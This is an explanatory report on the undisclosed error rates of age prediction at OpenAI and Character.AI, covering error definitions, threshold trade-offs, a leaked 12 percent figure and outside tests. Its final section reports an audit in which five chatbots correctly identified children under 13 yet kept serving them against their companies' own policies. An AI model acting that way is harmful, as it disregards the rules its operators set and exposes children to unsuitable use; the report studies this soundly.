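# Undisclosed error rates in AI companies' age prediction, and what disclosure would require

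## How do AI companies predict a user's age, and what counts as an error?

Age prediction software guesses whether a person is probably under 18 based on how they use their online account. AI chatbot companies such as OpenAI and Character.AI use it to decide which accounts get a restricted version. OpenAI also asks new users for a date of birth, but nobody checks the answer, so a 15-year-old who wants the adult version can enter an earlier year.

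OpenAI announced its plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and began the rollout in January 2026 with *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The restricted version got its present name that August, with *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). In this report, "teen mode" means any restricted version of this kind. OpenAI concedes that its guesses will sometimes be wrong. A guess can be too high or too low, and the two errors hurt different people. Specialists who measure these errors do not all use the same names for them.

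### Four ways to establish an age

Age assurance is the umbrella term for any method of establishing a user's age or age group. Age verification is only one of these methods, but people routinely confuse the two terms, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

The weakest method is age declaration, in which the user only states an age or ticks a box. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international framework standard for age assurance, classifies a system that relies on declaration alone as ineffective for deciding who gets age-restricted content.

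Age verification, by contrast, means checking a passport, driving licence or official record and calculating the person's age from the date of birth. The result depends on the document, so ISO/IEC require the document to be genuine and current, and to belong to the person presenting it.

Facial age estimation software estimates a person's age from a photograph or live selfie, without a document. It does not need to know whose face it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software, distinguishes it from face recognition in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024). Face recognition establishes identity by comparing a new picture with an old one, whereas age estimation uses a single picture, which the operator can then delete.

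Age prediction uses data the company already holds about an account and requires no action from the user, so a company can run it on millions of people who may never notice unless their treatment changes. The industry has no settled name for it. Biometric Update calls OpenAI's system "age inference", but ISO/IEC reserve that term for conclusions drawn from a verified fact, such as possession of a credit card that only adults can get. They class the analysis of behaviour as estimation, together with the analysis of faces. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on a paying ChatGPT subscriber who wanted to know why a credit card had not been enough to establish their age. In ISO/IEC terms, the subscriber was asking for inference, but OpenAI had estimated their age from behaviour.

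### One ChatGPT account, step by step

Suppose someone signs up for ChatGPT and gives a date of birth that makes them 24. If the date had made them 13 to 17, ChatGPT would have applied teen mode at once.

OpenAI can run its prediction model on an account even when the user has stated an age. The stated age is one input. According to OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, others may include the general topics of conversation, how and when the person uses the account, including the time of day, and how long the account has existed. OpenAI does not state there how much weight each signal carries, so an outsider cannot tell whether a question about algebra homework counts for more than a login at three in the afternoon.

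Software that turns evidence of varying strength into a yes-or-no decision normally uses a score and a threshold. The score might be a number between 0 and 1, higher for accounts that look more like a minor's, and the company treats an account as under 18 if its score is above the threshold. OpenAI's help page mentions neither, so applying this description to its system takes some guesswork, but the system must use something equivalent to both.

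OpenAI defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, and this rule is the one public clue about where the threshold lies. The company stated it in 2025 and repeated it at the rollout, and Le360's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens* reported it again in August 2026. The rule suggests a fairly low threshold, but it cannot be the whole rule, because read literally it would put nearly every new account in teen mode. A week-old account offers hardly any behaviour to go on, and OpenAI does not explain how much information is enough.

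If the score is above the threshold, the account stays active but moves into teen mode, and the holder gets an email and a prompt to verify. Holders who ignore both can normally keep using the account with the restrictions in place. According to an earlier OpenAI help page quoted by PC Gamer, however, users in Italy had 60 days from the prompt to verify before they lost certain features. To contest the restrictions, a user verifies through Persona, an outside firm that checks ages for OpenAI. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.

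OpenAI says Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. If the result is 18 or over, ChatGPT lifts the restrictions and OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account.

At the rollout, OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in teen mode would "always" have a quick way to confirm their age. But according to its help page, verification is not available to every account, although adults can use it at any time if an updated prediction has moved them into teen mode.

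Age predictions can change over time, so ChatGPT can treat an account as an adult's in March and put it in teen mode in June, or the reverse, even though the same person is using it. An error rate therefore depends on when it is measured. A company that checks accounts in the first week after sign-up could get a quite different rate from one that checks them after a year of use, even with the same model.

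Verification raises a different problem because age prediction stops once a user is verified. An ID check gives a date of birth, but a selfie alone presumably gives only another estimate, which can also be wrong. If a 17-year-old who looks 20 passes Persona's selfie check, age prediction will no longer apply to the account, and nothing in the user's later behaviour will correct the error.

### The two errors and their rates

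Every account has a true age group, whether or not anyone knows it, and a treatment. Crossing them gives four outcomes:

| | Treated as under 18 | Treated as 18 or over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Really under 18 | Correct: a minor in teen mode | False negative: a minor with the adult service |
| Really 18 or over | False positive: an adult in teen mode | Correct: an adult with the adult service |

"Positive" here has the sense that it has in medicine: the test has found what it was looking for, in this case a minor.

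The false-negative rate is the share of minors whom the company treats as adults:

false-negative rate = minors treated as adults ÷ all minors

The false-positive rate is the share of adults whom it treats as minors:

false-positive rate = adults treated as minors ÷ all adults

"All" means everyone whose account the prediction covers. Each rate uses a single row of the table, so the two have different denominators, and nobody can work out one from the other. Neither rate alone gives the share of flagged accounts that belong to adults, which also depends on how many minors use the service.

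### What each error costs

A false negative leaves a minor without the protections of teen mode. In that mode, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or romantic role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. The August 2026 version adds reminders to take breaks, and OpenAI wants ChatGPT to avoid romantic language with under-18s altogether, along with anything that encourages emotional dependence or implies that the software has feelings.

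A wrong age prediction can also affect parents. Teen protections are off by default on an account that ChatGPT identifies as adult, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* says the change can also end a linked parental-controls connection. The family can restore some of these settings afterwards. On that wording, wrongly identifying a 16-year-old as an adult could disconnect a parent who had set up the controls correctly.

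A false positive restricts an adult's use of the service. ChatGPT may limit what it writes for a novelist working on a violent scene. A graduate student may be sent to Study Mode, which teaches step by step, because teen mode can redirect a user who seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. The adult does avoid advertisements, which OpenAI keeps out of teen accounts. To leave teen mode, the adult has to give a selfie or an ID to a company they may never have heard of. Users whose complaints PiunikaWeb collected in November 2025, some two months before the announced rollout, objected to this requirement in a thread with hundreds of upvotes. Their wariness has some precedent. Biometric Update reports that the chat platform Discord dropped Persona after a user criticized the firm's privacy policy in detail.

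How serious each error is depends partly on values. Most people would probably think it worse for a 14-year-old to take part in a sexual role play than for an adult to lose an afternoon to an ID check, and OpenAI says it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom. The errors also differ in how easily they are discovered. An adult wrongly placed in teen mode gets an email, has a reason to object and can prove their age with a document. A minor wrongly given the adult service gets no notice, and would have every reason to keep quiet even if they did. A company will therefore learn a good deal about its false positives from complaints and successful appeals, but almost nothing about its false negatives.

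### Moving the threshold

A company can reduce either error whenever it likes by moving the threshold, and it pays with more of the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives scores to 1,100 accounts, of which 100 belong to minors and 1,000 to adults. The company can treat accounts as under 18 above a score of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6:

| Threshold | Minors treated as adults | False-negative rate | Adults treated as minors | False-positive rate |
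| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 5 of 100 | 5% | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 15 of 100 | 15% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 35 of 100 | 35% | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |

Every row uses the same model and the same accounts. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.2 protects 30 more minors but also puts 270 more adults in teen mode. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile is a judgment about the consequences described above, not an engineering question. However, a model whose signals separate teenagers from adults more accurately can lower both error rates at once.

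A company in this position could truthfully announce that it misses only 5 percent of minors, or that it inconveniences only 3 percent of adults, but it could not achieve both at any one of these thresholds. Either rate is nearly worthless as a measure of quality without the other rate at the same threshold, because a company can reduce the false-negative rate to zero by putting everybody in teen mode.

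Real measurements of facial age estimation show the same trade-off. Hanaoka and colleagues tested a rule common in shops that sell alcohol, under which anyone who looks younger than a "challenge age" set well above the legal limit has to show further proof. For a legal limit of 18 and a prototype from the British firm Yoti, raising the challenge age from 22 to 31 cut the share of minors who passed from 6.9 percent to 0.3 percent, but raised the share of adults who faced a further check from 4.7 to 19.9 percent. The trade-off still applies, but these figures are weighted averages over ages, from software submitted in 2023 and photographs taken in immigration offices. They are therefore no guide to how well such products work today, and even less of a guide to systems that predict age from chat behaviour.

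### A warning about the word "positive"

In its report, NIST counts minors who passed as false positives and adults who faced a further check as false negatives, the reverse of the table above. This is because a shop wants to know whether a customer is old enough to buy, so a "positive" is a customer who passes. ISO/IEC use the same convention in their standard, and NIST still used it in April 2026 in its report card on an algorithm from the Irish developer Daon.

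Both usages are acceptable, but mixing them can lead readers to misinterpret results. In a test of facial age estimation, a false-positive rate of 1 percent means that 1 percent of minors were accepted as adults, but a reader used to the other convention would think that 1 percent of adults were treated as minors. Here, a false negative is always a minor treated as an adult, and a false positive is always an adult treated as a minor. Figures from tests that use the opposite convention have been converted to match.

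## What have the companies disclosed about accuracy, and what has leaked?

OpenAI has published at least six documents that mention age prediction, and none contains an error rate. Press coverage of Character.AI's system contains none either. The only figure in circulation comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time. The outlets that repeated the figure did not explain what it was a percentage of, which makes it hard to use.

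### OpenAI's own words

In September 2025, four months before the rollout, OpenAI warned that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". It told families that parental controls would be the most reliable way to guide ChatGPT's behavior at home in the meantime. OpenAI was still building the system, so nobody could fairly have expected an error rate yet.

By the rollout in January 2026, that excuse no longer applied. OpenAI wrote then that running the system helps it learn "which signals improve accuracy", and that it uses what it learns to refine the model. Nobody can tell which signals improve accuracy without scoring the predictions, so OpenAI must compare at least some of them with something it trusts more, perhaps the results of Persona's checks. Those results would not be enough to establish how many minors the model misses, because the people who go to Persona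 are presumably mostly adults who want their restrictions lifted. Still, OpenAI seems to have had some internal measure of accuracy in January, and it published none of it.

In the January post, OpenAI also says it is in dialogue with the American Psychological Association and two other outside bodies. It credits expert input with shaping the content restrictions, which apply after the model has guessed a user's age. OpenAI mentions no outside evaluation of those guesses, and no check on whether the model errs more often for some groups of users than for others.

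OpenAI came closest to proposing an industry-wide standard in *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (May 2026), a paper addressed to European lawmakers. It calls for rules under which companies would use age prediction, let users appeal the result, and apply a protective default whenever they cannot establish with "sufficient confidence" whether someone is under 18. OpenAI does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It also asks that companies publish child safety policies explaining their safeguards and parental tools, but a company that missed 5 percent of minors and one that missed 40 percent could both comply by publishing the same policy.

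OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a one-page comparison of adult and teen accounts, has a row for age prediction. In the adult column, the system "applies adult experience by default", and in the teen column it applies the teen experience. The sheet describes only what happens when the prediction is correct, not what happens when the system mistakes an adult for a teenager or a teenager for an adult.

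When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it promised to "measure and publish what we are learning". It began by adding under-18 evaluations to its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. OpenAI says these evaluations test how well a model meets teen-specific standards in difficult cases involving self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content, or age-restricted goods and services. The results are useful, but they cover only how ChatGPT responds to users it already treats as teenagers. They don't show how often teenagers are misclassified as adults, and even a perfect score wouldn't help a 16-year-old who was given the adult service.

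The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* pointed out that OpenAI had not said how accurately age prediction performed in testing. The article called for figures on how many under-18s the system catches and how many of those then get out of teen mode. An error rate measured only at the moment of prediction would miss the second group. The article concluded that neither figure "exists yet", which may be too strong, because OpenAI could well have both and not have published them.

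OpenAI does share some numbers about teen safety. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told Engadget that OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour when a teenager writes something that triggers an alert, and that employees review the flagged content first. An outsider could hold the company to that target. But when asked about randomized trials of Study Mode, Jonas reported gains and declined to give figures.

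OpenAI says on its current help page, "Age prediction is not perfect." It then tells users who are 18 or older what to do if they think their category is wrong, but it doesn't tell parents what to do if ChatGPT treats their child as an adult. OpenAI does explain that anyone can see an account's category in its settings, so a parent using the child's phone could discover the mistake. An adult in teen mode can often correct the error from the settings menu, but the menu doesn't show the "Verify age" option for accounts that ChatGPT already identifies as adult, so a family can't use it to correct the opposite error.

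### Character.AI, and the companies with less on record

Age predictions have much larger consequences at Character.AI, where users chat with characters that other users have created. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, after first limiting them to two hours a day (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). A false positive at OpenAI gives an adult a more cautious ChatGPT, but at Character.AI it removes open-ended chat, the main thing the adult came for. A false negative at Character.AI leaves a minor with a feature that the company decided minors should not have.

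Character.AI's system has more than one layer. According to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a repost of a report from The Verge, an in-house model classifies users by the type of characters they choose to chat with and other data from the site or third parties. PiunikaWeb (2025) adds login information to the list and reports that Character.AI expected this first layer to settle most cases without asking users for more personal data. Other users might have to show an ID to Persona. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* also describes a combination of in-house and outside tools.

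Character.AI's use of third-party data could make its system harder to check than OpenAI's. The signals OpenAI names all come from the ChatGPT account itself, so a researcher can produce them by creating an account and using it for some weeks. But an invented user has no history with the third parties Character.AI consults, and the press accounts do not name those parties.

Within a day, critics complained about missing detail. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents several plaintiffs against Character.AI, welcomed the ban as a good first step but told Fortune that the company had not addressed "how they will operationalize age verification". Megan Garcia, who sued the company after her son's suicide, called its solution "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).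 Both wanted an explanation of the method, which Character.AI could have given by thoroughly describing its signals, without disclosing how often it was wrong.

Users reported some evidence of errors that November, but it is hard to interpret. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that adults were being warned that they would lose chat access, while the pop-up that would have let them prove their age was missing. A community moderator sent them to a support article explaining that Character.AI was introducing the pop-up gradually and that users who did not see it did not need to act yet. Other users then worked out that someone who had met no time limit or restriction before the warning might not have been flagged at all. If the people affected could not tell whether the system had classed them as minors, counting their complaints would be a poor way to estimate the false-positive rate.

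Other chatbot companies also need to tell minors from adults. Anthropic has a help page called *Age assurance on Claude*. Nolan reported in October 2025 that Meta had announced controls that let parents block their children from chatting with its AI characters. The controls were due in early 2026 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Such controls help only if Meta knows which account belongs to the child.

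The table shows what OpenAI and Character.AI have made public. Neither has published error figures, so the table has no column for their denominators.

| Source and date | Signals named | Policy when age is uncertain | Error figure | Outside evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, plan, September 2025 | None | Teen mode | None | None mentioned |
| OpenAI, rollout, January 2026 | Account history, active hours, usage patterns, stated age | Teen mode | None | None mentioned |
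| OpenAI, European proposals, May 2026 | None | "More protective" default | None | None mentioned |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Stated age | Not given | None | None mentioned for age prediction |
| OpenAI, current help page | General topics, active hours, usage, account history | Not given | None | None mentioned |
| Character.AI, October 2025, from press accounts | Characters chosen, login information, activity, third-party data | Not reported | None reported | None reported |

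Outsiders have begun to examine the version of ChatGPT that users get when they are predicted to be teenagers. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens that did not work as promised. Like the system cards, that finding concerns what teenagers encounter in teen mode.

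### Where the 12 percent comes from

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on "adult mode", a planned version of ChatGPT that would have held erotic conversations with adults. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced it the previous October. In January OpenAI briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight researchers and experts, who unanimously objected. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and some minors to gain access. The Journal included the 12 percent figure in the same report as a sign that the fear about minors was reasonable.

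Three outlets that relayed the figure worded it differently. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* said the system was misidentifying underage users as adults about 12 percent of the time "at one point". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* said it did so in roughly 12 percent of cases "at times". Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, didn't say when. "At one point" suggests a single measurement that OpenAI may since have improved on, whereas "at times" suggests a rate that went up and down. A reader of Keegan's version could easily take 12 percent for the system's fixed rate.

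The outlets also disagree about what to call the system that made the errors. Engadget calls it age verification technology, The Decoder an age detection system and Keegan an age estimation feature. The 12 percent error rate would mean something quite different if it described Persona's document and selfie checks. But OpenAI's reply, as Engadget relays it, was about its "prediction algorithm", so the Journal almost certainly meant age prediction.

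None of the three identifies the source of the number or explains whether it came from a laboratory test, an internal document or the live service. They don't corroborate one another, since all three were summarizing the same newspaper report. OpenAI's response gives the figure some credibility. The company told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof, but in Engadget's account it did not dispute the 12 percent. If the figure is genuine, somebody measured or estimated the errors on minors, which are the harder ones to find, and the public lacks an error rate because OpenAI has withheld it.

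OpenAI's reply is nearly impossible to check because the company named no standard and gave no score against one. The phrase "not foolproof" would be true whether the system missed one minor in a thousand or one in three.

### What happened to adult mode

Both Engadget and The Decoder combined the 12 percent with a figure of about 100 million young users a week, and concluded that millions of minors could have gained access to erotic chats. That conclusion assumes that ChatGPT would have opened adult mode to everyone it *predicted* to be an adult. Altman originally proposed erotica for "verified adults", a narrower group, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). If OpenAI had required a passport from each of them, a 15-year-old wrongly predicted to be an adult would still have had to get past Persona. However, Keegan reports that people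 within OpenAI warned that minors would probably reach the feature because the age estimation was imperfect. They seem to have expected prediction to control access, at least in part.

OpenAI never launched adult mode, so no minor got in by this route. Altman had aimed for December 2025, and an OpenAI executive later moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. In early March a spokesperson announced a further delay so that the company could concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). Later that month OpenAI put the project on hold indefinitely, which the Financial Times first reported and OpenAI confirmed on 26 March (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

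There is little evidence that the 12 percent figure led to the cancellation. The spokesperson's statement in early March discussed only priorities, and Android Authority inferred at the time that the team had not run into roadblocks. The Decoder, though, reports that OpenAI also acknowledged internal concerns and technical challenges. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to opposition from staff, investors and advisors, in a week when OpenAI also shut down its video generator, Sora. Errors in age prediction may have been among the objections.

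ChatGPT's adult mode is dormant but could return. According to Android Authority, OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported in September that there was still no launch date and that ChatGPT's ordinary restrictions still applied to requests for erotic writing. For now, a minor whom ChatGPT takes for an adult gets the ordinary adult service, with neither teen mode's protections nor access to adult mode. If adult mode returned, each false negative would be more serious, even at the same error rate.

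### Twelve percent of what?

"Minors misclassified as adults 12 percent of the time" could describe at least three different measurements. The number of children involved varies more than twentyfold depending on which of them, if any, OpenAI made.

The natural interpretation is that 12 percent is the false-negative rate among all minors, which would mean 12 million missed out of 100 million minors a week. Engadget and The Decoder evidently had this calculation in mind, although both wrote only "millions".

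There is reason to doubt it, however, because teenagers who state their real age go straight into teen mode, and the model is needed only to identify minors who give an adult's date of birth. OpenAI might well have tested the model on those users alone. In that case, the 12 percent applies to a smaller group, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. If that group were 30 million, the system would miss 3.6 million minors a week, or 3.6 percent of the total.

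If the 12 percent does refer to all minors, the model could be much worse. In the same invented example, the 70 million minors who told the truth about their age are already in teen mode, so all 12 million errors must fall among the 30 million who did not. The model would then miss 40 percent of the minors whom only it can catch. The published figure is compatible with either an 88 percent or a 60 percent chance of detecting a child who has lied about their age, and that child's parent would want to know which is correct.

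The 12 percent could also mean the share of minors among the accounts that the system judges to be adult. The two readings sound similar but are very different. Suppose that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, of whom 100 million are minors, and that the system recognizes every adult correctly. The 700 million adults would then be 88 percent of the accounts judged adult, which would total about 795 million. About 95 million of those accounts would belong to minors, so the system would have missed nearly all of the 100 million minors.

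| If 12 percent is a share of | Minors treated as adults each week | As a share of all minors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All minors | 12 million | 12% |
| Minors who gave an adult's age (assumed to be 30 million) | 3.6 million | 3.6% |
| Accounts judged adult (assuming 800 million users and no false positives) | About 95 million | About 95% |

We can more or less rule out the last row. Under that reading, the system could catch more than half of the minors only if it also wrongly put over 330 million adults in teen mode, and complaints on that scale would have been hard to overlook. The reading also cannot be right if large numbers of teenagers state their age honestly, because ChatGPT never treats those teenagers as adults. Taking "12 percent of the time" literally, as 12 percent of *all* the system's decisions, fails for the same reasons, since it would mean 96 million missed minors. However,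 a test sample may not have the same mix of ages as the live service. With a different mix, 12 percent of the accounts judged adult could be a much less alarming result, but nobody could then multiply it by ChatGPT's weekly users.

That leaves the two smaller totals, and it is unclear which is right. The reported wording fits the share of all minors slightly better, but the narrower group is a sensible one to test because of how ChatGPT handles stated ages.

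The 100 million figure is no more certain than the 12 percent. The Decoder refers to underage users, but Engadget refers to teens, which includes 18- and 19-year-olds. If ages 13 to 19 were equally common, only about 71 million of the 100 million would be under 18, and a 12 percent miss rate would mean 8.6 million missed minors instead of 12 million. It is also unclear how OpenAI, or the Journal, arrived at the count. OpenAI has to estimate its users' ages, so it must also estimate how many of them are young. If the 100 million included only the minors OpenAI had identified, and it missed 12 percent of all minors, the true total would be about 114 million and the number missed about 14 million.

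The total also depends on where the system was running. In January OpenAI expected to introduce age prediction in the European Union within weeks, but in its European proposals of May it still described the launch there as coming "soon". If the 100 million is a worldwide figure, it includes European teenagers whose ages the system was apparently not yet predicting when the Journal published. For those who had given an adult's date of birth, the miss rate was in effect 100 percent. People who use ChatGPT without logging in lower the total, because OpenAI gives them the more protective version by default, so minors among them are not mistakenly given the adult version.

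### The numbers missing beside it

Even if OpenAI confirmed that 12 percent was its false-negative rate among all minors, we could tell little from it about the system's quality, because the accounts of the Journal's report give no false-positive rate. A system that misses 12 percent of minors would be rather impressive if it restricted 2 percent of adults, but close to useless if it restricted 40 percent.

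ChatGPT's age prediction has misclassified some adults as teens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck with teen restrictions after the rollout, and Tom's Guide mentions similar complaints in March. These anecdotes don't establish the error rate, because a few hundred angry posts are consistent with a very low rate or a high one. With 700 million adult users, each percentage point of false positives would affect 7 million people, most of whom would never write to a journalist.

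The threshold is also unknown, and the leaked 12 percent figure is harder to interpret because OpenAI defaults to teen mode when in doubt. If OpenAI measured the figure with that rule in force, the system still classified about one minor in eight as an adult, which would be discouraging. But if the figure came from a test of the model alone, with a neutral threshold, the live service would miss fewer minors and restrict more adults than the test implied.

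The date of a measurement matters because OpenAI says it refines the model continuously. A measurement from before January would describe a system that the public never used. One from March would predate half a year of changes to the model, and the service now places teenagers in a product with a new name and new rules. The error rate may have fallen since then, or it may have risen, for instance if teenagers have learned which habits reveal their age.

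Finally, the makeup of the test sample could have greatly raised or lowered the miss rate. Seventeen-year-olds are harder to tell from adults than 13-year-olds are, so the same model would miss more minors in a sample full of older teenagers. It would also miss more in a sample of new accounts with little behaviour to analyse. Coverage of the Journal's report doesn't give the sample's size, ages or countries, or explain how the testers knew that the minors in it were minors.

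## What have outside tests found?

Outsiders cannot see how OpenAI classifies its real users, so researchers have tested chatbots with invented users whose ages they choose. In 2026, Common Sense Media testers wrote as young teenagers for a week on several ChatGPT accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and saw none of the accounts move into teen mode. In an earlier academic audit, five popular chatbots nearly always identified an invented child's age group correctly once the child had stated an age, but then continued the conversation. Neither test yields a false-negative rate. The public evidence on false positives is mostly complaints from adults.

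### A week as a 13-year-old

Common Sense Media's test of age prediction is a small part of the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), which its Youth AI Safety Institute released on 7 October. Most of the roughly 4,000 prompts came from accounts with a stated age between 13 and 17, which ChatGPT puts in teen mode without needing a prediction. To test prediction, the Institute used "several" accounts with a stated age of 19, but it does not give the exact number.

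The testers posed as young adolescents, mentioning puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. They wrote during and after school hours. According to The Indian Express, they sent 982 prompts over seven days in more than 160 chats, or about six per chat. Sometimes they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies and could state the age correctly, but it never asked for proof of age, and no account moved into teen mode.

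ChatGPT probably uses separate systems to write replies and to predict age. The language model bases its replies on the conversation, while age prediction evaluates the account. OpenAI lists "general topics you talk about" among the signals for age prediction but doesn't mention what users say about their own age. Parents therefore can't tell how much a typed "I'm 13" affects the prediction, if at all. The Institute warns that a parent who sees ChatGPT reply to a child as it would to a 13-year-old may conclude that the teen protections are on.

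The test had no control accounts with the same stated age but adult behavior, so a system that moved every new account into teen mode within a week would have passed. The testers all worked from the San Francisco Bay Area, and at least one account had a paid subscription, which may be uncommon among 13-year-olds. They also sent about 140 prompts a day across the accounts, some during school hours. If OpenAI's model relies heavily on time of day, the prompts sent during school hours may have made the accounts look older.

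### What OpenAI said about the test

According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that its age prediction deliberately relies on multiple signals instead of simply accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, the company says, users get added content protections that are weaker than those of teen mode.

Requiring several signals is reasonable, because a system that reacted to one sentence would put some adults in teen mode, such as a parent who types "I am 13" to see what happens or a novelist writing in a character's voice. But the Institute's testers supplied far more than one sentence, so this part of the reply doesn't explain much of what they found.

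The two-week wait is a better defence, because the test lasted seven days and some or all of the accounts might have moved into teen mode in the second week. The test shows only that the system did not move these accounts within a week. OpenAI's help page does not mention a two-week wait. The Institute sent OpenAI a draft before publication and added an editorial note about a delay in the parental alerts that OpenAI had pointed out, but it added no such note about age prediction. Either OpenAI did not raise the two-week wait at that stage or the Institute left it out. The Institute recommends that OpenAI state how quickly teen protections should activate.

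The interim protections are also hard to reconcile with the Institute's report that the testers saw no extra safeguards. Both accounts could be true if the weaker protections apply from a new user's first message, since testers watching for a change would then see none. In that case, new adult users would presumably get these protections too.

If OpenAI's description is right, the false-negative rate for minors who give an adult's age starts high and falls as their accounts get older. A 14-year-old could stay in this early period of high error by opening a new account every two weeks. A single error rate for the whole service would not show the change with account age.

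OpenAI's more prominent objection concerns a different part of the assessment, the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. Its statement in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) says that "the bulk of their testing" may have ended before parental controls were active. Alerts require a link between two accounts, and OpenAI told the Institute that the link must be about three hours old before they work. This delay affects only the alerts. In KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, an NPR story, the Institute's director, Tom Siegel, says that several of the links were older than that and still produced no alerts. The age-19 accounts were not part of the alert test, so this dispute does not affect their results.

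The Youth AI Safety Institute also has financial ties to companies it tests. It lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among its funders, alongside philanthropies such as the Hewlett Foundation, and says it keeps complete editorial independence. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story, also reports that the Institute's parent organization, Common Sense Media, receives money from OpenAI. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI announced joint support for a California ballot measure that would require companies to use age assurance. It is hard to say which way these ties would bias the result, because the Institute has money from both a foundation tied to OpenAI and one of OpenAI's main competitors, and its parent organization campaigns for the kind of technology it was testing. The age-19 test is easy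 to repeat, so others can check the result.

### What chatbots can tell from a conversation

The mismatch between ChatGPT's replies and its treatment of the account had a precedent. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, an academic paper from February 2026, reports 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. The researchers tested whether the chatbots could work out a user's age from the conversation alone, and whether they would act on it when the user was a child under 13. At the time, all five companies' policies barred children that young, though Google allowed them to use Gemini with a parent's consent.

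A script opened a private browser window and typed messages that a child might write. Some stated an age or a school grade, while others only hinted at one. For a 7-year-old, one hint was a misspelled question about adding dimes and pennies. After each message, the script prompted the chatbot to estimate the user's age. It ended by requesting a short poem about dogs, to check whether the chatbot would still answer. In one set of experiments, each chat contained a single clue. In the other, the script sent six hints in a row, then five explicit statements.

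The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it put the child anywhere under 13. The results below combine all five chatbots:

| Child's age | Correct after one explicit statement | Correct after one hint | Correct after six hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 91% | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 92% | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 95% | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 96% | 3% | 7% |
| All | 93% | 19% | 42% |

In the longer chats, accuracy after explicit statements of age rose to 99 percent. Those high figures measure little more than whether a chatbot can repeat what the user has just typed. Even so, in one session ChatGPT accepted a birthday that made the user 5, then estimated the user's age as 16 in the next exchange.

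The hints come closer to real age prediction, because a teenager who has lied at sign-up is unlikely to state their real age in a chat. Accuracy rose from 19 to 42 percent as hints accumulated, but the 5-year-olds, whose spelling revealed their age, raised that average a lot. After six hints, the chatbots were right about the 11-year-olds in only one of 15 chats. An 11-year-old is close to the researchers' cutoff of 13. OpenAI's cutoff is 18, so its hard cases are 16- and 17-year-olds, and the audit has little evidence about them. In the longer chats, 87 percent of the checks on its teenage persona produced an estimate between 13 and 17, but that persona asked about Advanced Placement exams and the varsity soccer team, which reveal much more about a 17-year-old's age than a request for a pasta recipe would.

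None of the chatbots blocked a child in any of the 720 experiments with personas aged 5 to 11. In two experiments, the chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult, but not to get consent for using the chatbot. The paper calls this pattern "willful ignorance", partly because the chatbots gave estimates more readily when the user seemed older. That may be too harsh a description of the wrong guesses, since adults probably make up most of these chatbots' users and "adult" is a sensible guess when there is little evidence of age. But this does not explain why the chatbots continued the conversation after correctly identifying a 7-year-old.

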